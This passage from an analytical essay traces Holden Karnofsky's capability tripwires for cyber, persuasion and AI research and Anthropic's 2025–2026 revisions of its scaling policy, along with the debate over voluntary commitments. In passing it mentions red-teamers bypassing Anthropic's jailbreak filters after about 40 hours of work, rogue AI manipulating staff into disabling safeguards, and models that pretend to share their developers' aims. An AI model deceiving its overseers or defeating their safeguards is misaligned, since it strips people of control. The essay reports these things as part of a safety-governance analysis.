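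Defenders benefit from the same abilities. CSIS reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the July intrusion in hours instead of days. In a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. But organisations must install a patch before it protects them, and having more AI-written patches does not necessarily speed up installation. Karnofsky suggested that a developer whose model reached either cyber tripwire should closely assess its value to both attackers and defenders before releasing it widely. That advice suits this capability, because most of its first users seem to have used it for defence.

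### Persuasion

Karnofsky's persuasion tripwire is AI that dramatically increases what professional persuaders achieve per dollar, for example in the number of people who change their vote. He chose this definition partly because researchers already know roughly what television advertising and canvassing achieve. In his limit eval, persuasion experts would design the best AI-based campaign they could, perhaps a chatbot that learns about each user and tailors its arguments. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to this campaign, a traditional one or a control group, then compare their views or voting plans.

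The possible harms call for opposite policies. If AI companies prohibit political persuasion, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2024, people who break the rules or steal a model may gain an advantage. If companies allow it, wealthy campaigns may be able to buy more influence. Karnofsky thought that reaching the tripwire should prompt an intensive review, and that in some cases the best response might be to let everyone use the model. He also saw the tripwire as an early warning of worse dangers, such as rogue AI manipulating a company's employees into disabling safeguards. He could not quantify the harm of a manipulated election, and claimed only that it was plausibly large enough to justify including the tripwire on his list.

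*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) came out five months later and is very close to this proposal. Joshua Kalla had commented on the persuasion section of Karnofsky's paper. The study used simulations based on real-world figures to estimate the cost of persuading one voter, which was between $48 and $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 with traditional campaigning. A campaign using chatbots would therefore persuade between 1.4 and 2.1 times as many voters for the same money. That would matter in a close election, but the tripwire requires a dramatic gain, and this one is modest.

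Cost per voter also leaves out how many voters a campaign can reach. A television advertisement interrupts people who are watching something else, whereas a chatbot has to get them into a conversation. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies because it was so hard to draw people into these conversations on a large scale, but that the risk would probably grow as more people used chatbots. CSIS similarly noted in 2026 that propaganda needs an audience and a place on the platforms people use. The cost estimates date from May 2025, so they don't cover the much stronger models of late 2026.

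Companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs in a safety framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's tracked risks in April 2025, leaving it to the company's usage rules and other policies. Google still tests for "harmful manipulation" against a capability threshold, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on it alongside weapons and cyber attacks.

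### AI research

A model reaches the last tripwire if it can do everything that the main research teams at a top AI company do, or the equivalent, at a similar total cost. It also reaches the tripwire if it can in some other way make AI improve dramatically faster than the already rapid pace of 2022–2024.

Karnofsky estimated that the leading AI teams had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each. A model that could replace them might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more, who could then build still better models. This feedback loop could quickly produce the other dangerous capabilities. It could also change training methods faster than anyone could check them for signs of rogue AI, and turn a lead of a few months into a large military advantage. He called the gravest of these risks "speculative and highly debatable" but included the tripwire because the stakes were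 high. He also expected AI to automate its own field before other kinds of research, so the tripwire would give early warning of automation in other fields.

Karnofsky proposed testing models on realistic research tasks and also watching for acceleration in their general performance. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Day-to-day research is messier than a benchmark, and in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of how long a task AI can complete, based on METR's benchmark trend, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

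The most striking sign of acceleration comes from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026 OpenAI published the *loss* of its models, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. *Perplexity*, which is e to the power L, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

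*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, which covered 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

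This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability measure cited in Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models improved greatly in that time, so the slow decline in loss understates earlier progress and makes the later acceleration look larger.

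Broader measures are more relevant to Karnofsky's tripwire and less dramatic. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested an explanation on 5 December for why loss had departed from its trend while two capability indices had not. Models differ in how well they use extra output, which might account for the gap. Three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined did accelerate, but around the time reasoning models arrived, well before February 2026. The loss figures may also have technical flaws. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and tested the models on a small amount of text.

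The tripwire also requires AI to have caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Two years of human research would then have taken effect at once, followed by several larger training runs. In that case the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has caught up, whereas it could continue or speed up if AI-led research is the cause. Ten months of data from one company are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

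Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. On this evidence, Google's models had not reached the tripwire in either way.

A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI greatly speeds up some tasks while other tasks limit overall progress. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment, but it does not rule out an acceleration at OpenAI, which used a different measure on different models.

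Outsiders have little chance of settling the question. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. Anthropic later gave METR much more access, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could speed up other developers.

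## How researchers responded, and why Karnofsky changed his approach

No one seems to have published a detailed reply to the tripwire paper. Researchers have instead argued about if-then commitments in general, and mostly about Anthropic's. Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version, which Anthropic adopted on 24 February 2026, no longer committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

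### How far the idea spread

In December 2024, Karnofsky could point to three companies with relatively detailed frameworks. By early 2026 there were twelve, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research institute GovAI. California and New York have passed laws that require leading developers to publish such frameworks, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement.

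Governments adopted the idea of published frameworks more readily than the promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his post explaining Anthropic's change, Karnofsky wrote that regulation had not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that if-then commitments were dead and that campaigners should seek immediate limits on training. He overstated his case by writing that no company had signed on to if-then commitments, since sixteen did in Seoul, but no company is known to have stopped training a model because of one.

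### Anthropic's thresholds and the paper's wording

Two of the tripwires have close counterparts in Anthropic's policy. The table paraphrases the tripwire paper, Anthropic's summary of the March 2025 revision, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| | Karnofsky, December 2024 | Anthropic, March 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced weapons | Several moderately resourced states could match a well-resourced team of top experts as of 2023 | Moderately resourced state programmes get substantial uplift | A well-resourced team no longer needs the rare specialist it would have needed with the AI of 2023 |
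| AI research | AI replaces a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or progress is dramatically faster than in 2022–2024 | Two thresholds: AI automates entry-level research; AI dramatically speeds up effective scaling | AI replaces all research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubles the rate of progress |

The March 2025 revision used the paper's phrase "moderately resourced state programs" less than three months after Karnofsky joined Anthropic. This suggests he influenced the wording, but he had drawn up his list partly from conversations with company teams, so the phrase could have come from them. The July 2026 wording is even closer to the paper's. It uses a 2023 baseline for weapons, and AI can meet its research threshold either by fully replacing researchers or by speeding up progress. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions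 of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates, much like the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, which Karnofsky had cited. He led the rewrite on which the July 2026 version is based, so he plausibly influenced it, but the resemblance doesn't prove that he did.

Under Anthropic's definition, progress has doubled when effective compute grows as much in one year as it normally would in two. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold (3 × 3). Doubled progress would then mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in one year. Researchers who became twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains much of the doubling.

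The new policy has no counterpart to Karnofsky's cyber and persuasion tripwires. Anthropic had previously assessed cyber operations without setting a formal threshold, and the February version dropped them. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may consider cyberattacks unlikely to be catastrophic, which would fit Karnofsky's own doubts about how much damage they would do. The discovery of software vulnerabilities triggers no safeguards under the policy he led, although it is where the evidence that AI has reached a tripwire is strongest.

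### Promises that could move

Critics had long suspected that companies would change their commitments before those commitments became burdensome. As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But the company could amend the policy. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer it had promised, and it changed the policy to note this. On 14 May 2025, it stopped requiring its third-level security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and it declared that level of protection active the same month.

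There was an argument for each change. Nobody knew how to measure the buffer with confidence, and Karnofsky thinks that stopping skilled employees with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available. But a company that sets its own standard and judges its own compliance can always find arguments like these when a deadline arrives.

Some critics would apply if-then commitments in hindsight. They ask what a cautious developer would have promised in 2020, perhaps to halt if a model showed signs of deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, so these critics argue that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They would want a pause even if it were unclear whether a model had crossed the line, as long as it looked potentially dangerous. The weakness of this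 argument is that people can choose the old thresholds after seeing which ones models have passed. However, it does guard against a company deciding, once its own model reaches a threshold, that the threshold was never very alarming.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic. He presents the change mainly as a correction of design flaws, and denies that it was a response to high risk from current models or to a recent loss of hope in regulation.

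Karnofsky thought the worst flaw concerned the levels above the third. People generally understood the old policy to require protecting model weights against state-backed thieves once models could help with advanced weapons or greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those capabilities within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could have the security ready by then only by pausing, possibly for years, or by accepting restrictions that would slow it just as much. A RAND report on securing model weights had described its highest level of security as "currently not possible".

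He also thought that Anthropic should not pause alone while others carried on. A finding that a model had crossed one of these lines would therefore have greatly damaged the company, with little public benefit in his view. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think any of Anthropic's calls were unreasonable, but some were close. Two weeks before the new policy came out, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

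His second reason is what he calls the *grey zone*, in which a developer can't convincingly show that a risk is either low or high. Anthropic entered it in May 2025, when it activated its third-level safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices build weapons. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite supporting a large laboratory trial. Anthropic and METR had expected that crossing a threshold would prompt governments and other companies to act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single threshold could come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade the public. He thinks a company that paused in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

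This is a good argument against pausing to raise the alarm, but a weaker one against pausing as a precaution, because a company that cannot show its model is safe may be about to cause the harm itself. Bengio and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer, so a model in the grey zone would have to wait. Karnofsky answers that the waiting company would fall behind less careful ones, and that policymakers have little interest in treating AI as dangerous until proven safe. His case for continuing through the grey zone therefore depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped.

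### Goals a company can reach

Karnofsky's third reason is that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, which he concludes from comparing what the old policy did and did not achieve. Similarly, a runner trying for a personal record will probably run faster than one trying for a world record.

Resistance to jailbreaks is Karnofsky's main example of success. Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Researchers prioritized them largely because of the policy. Many departments then had to work together to keep running costs down, deal with wrongly blocked customers and decide on exemptions. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure it was worth the effort.

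Habryka doubted that the filters would slow a serious attacker, and estimated that any model could be jailbroken with roughly ten hours' work. His example concerned chemical weapons, which the filters did not cover at the time. The team behind that example replied that it had later bypassed the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic had fixed the flaw after the team reported it. The filters are therefore a real obstacle but not a decisive one. Forty hours is a small part of a weapons project, but an attacker who has to send many suspicious requests is easier to catch.

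Karnofsky thinks the policy had mixed results for security. It led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster and to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes large weight files harder to steal. But he worries that it also drew attention away from dull, general improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. He accepts some of the blame because he stressed protecting weights himself.

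The new conclusion fits poorly with the tripwire paper. One of the paper's five criteria selects capabilities whose safeguards are hard to build, and a company is most likely to be unable to meet its targets for those capabilities. Governments can still use a list of dangerous capabilities to see where they need to act, but it may be a poor basis for one company's promises.

### What replaced the commitments

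Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the weapons-advice threshold, the company will keep its existing protections or improve on them. For the higher thresholds, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are safe, which will probably require security against states. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard if other developers don't. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

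Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to report on its progress and to try not to weaken a goal just because it failed to reach it. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company is going ahead. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest than ones whose findings could trigger a pause.

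Anthropic had revised the policy four times by July. In April it stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. The July version covers weapons that could do about as much harm as COVID-19, far less than the February version required.

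Early results from the Roadmap are good, though some goals were easy. By April, Anthropic had met its goal of launching "moonshot" security research, which required only that the projects begin. It then set more detailed goals for them. A harder goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic set this target itself and judged, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), that an automated system had met it in October, almost three months early.

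### The dispute over trust

Hardly anyone argued that Anthropic should pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He complained that Anthropic's staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In one public exchange, a critic wrote that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the change, Hubinger said he had been describing where the lines were and had not claimed that they would never move.

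That defence is accurate about the text, which always allowed revisions, but such replies still left people with the impression of firmer commitments. Drake Thomas, an employee who thinks the new policy is better, conceded that early versions and many employees' statements, including some of his own, had made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement. Both he and Habryka exempt Karnofsky from this criticism, as they found his statements consistent.

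The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had benefited from this impression, using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. On voluntary promises, he replied that the aim had been to prepare the way for regulation by showing that such commitments could work.

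Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to break a promise under pressure. He still held that it had broken promises people relied on, and that anything it now called a commitment was only a statement of intent. He also saw a problem with Karnofsky's complaint that people treated revisions as dishonourable. Little enforces a voluntary promise except people's anger when it is broken, so a company that cites that anger as a reason to promise less removes that penalty.

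Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and offered something in return. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They were less satisfied with what Anthropic offered, since the company still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. They suggested binding promises it could easily have kept, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval before it releases very capable models. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

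### What changed in Karnofsky's view

Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies, and his earlier writing largely supports him. In his September 2024 paper, he expected regulation to take over from voluntary promises and suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals would not stop. He pointed to both when a commenter on his 2026 post saw a contradiction with the paper. Another commenter replied that the paper's basic definition had companies delaying their work "if needed", and that it would be odd if this meant "unless others carry on" without saying so. The paper did include the exception, but a reader could easily have thought it was meant only for unlikely emergencies.

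Karnofsky changed his mind about how to choose safeguards. In 2024 he asked what would reduce a risk to a low level, and hoped companies would either find a way to do it or object in time. In 2026 he started from what a company could realistically achieve, and left the question of what would make the risk low to recommendations for governments and the industry. He also came to think that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had believed, and that a bad one could do harm by distorting a company's priorities and its judgement of its own models.

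### November 2026

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the new policy's threshold for AI research. It based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. By Karnofsky's account, the old policy would have forced the company to slow down or stop if a model had crossed the equivalent threshold. The new one calls for security research, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports. Anthropic declared the threshold met before any released model had clearly met it, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company judges itself more frankly when the consequences are milder.

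On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause in development infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposed laws that would limit the speed of AI progress. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. In early December it was too soon to tell whether this pause would qualify.

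Amodei's proposed laws would also require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators embedded in AI companies. Karnofsky's objection to stopping alone would not apply if such rules bound every leading developer. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it was possible to build AI safely. That is still an if-then promise, but it has no capability threshold or test, so outsiders could not tell when it applied.
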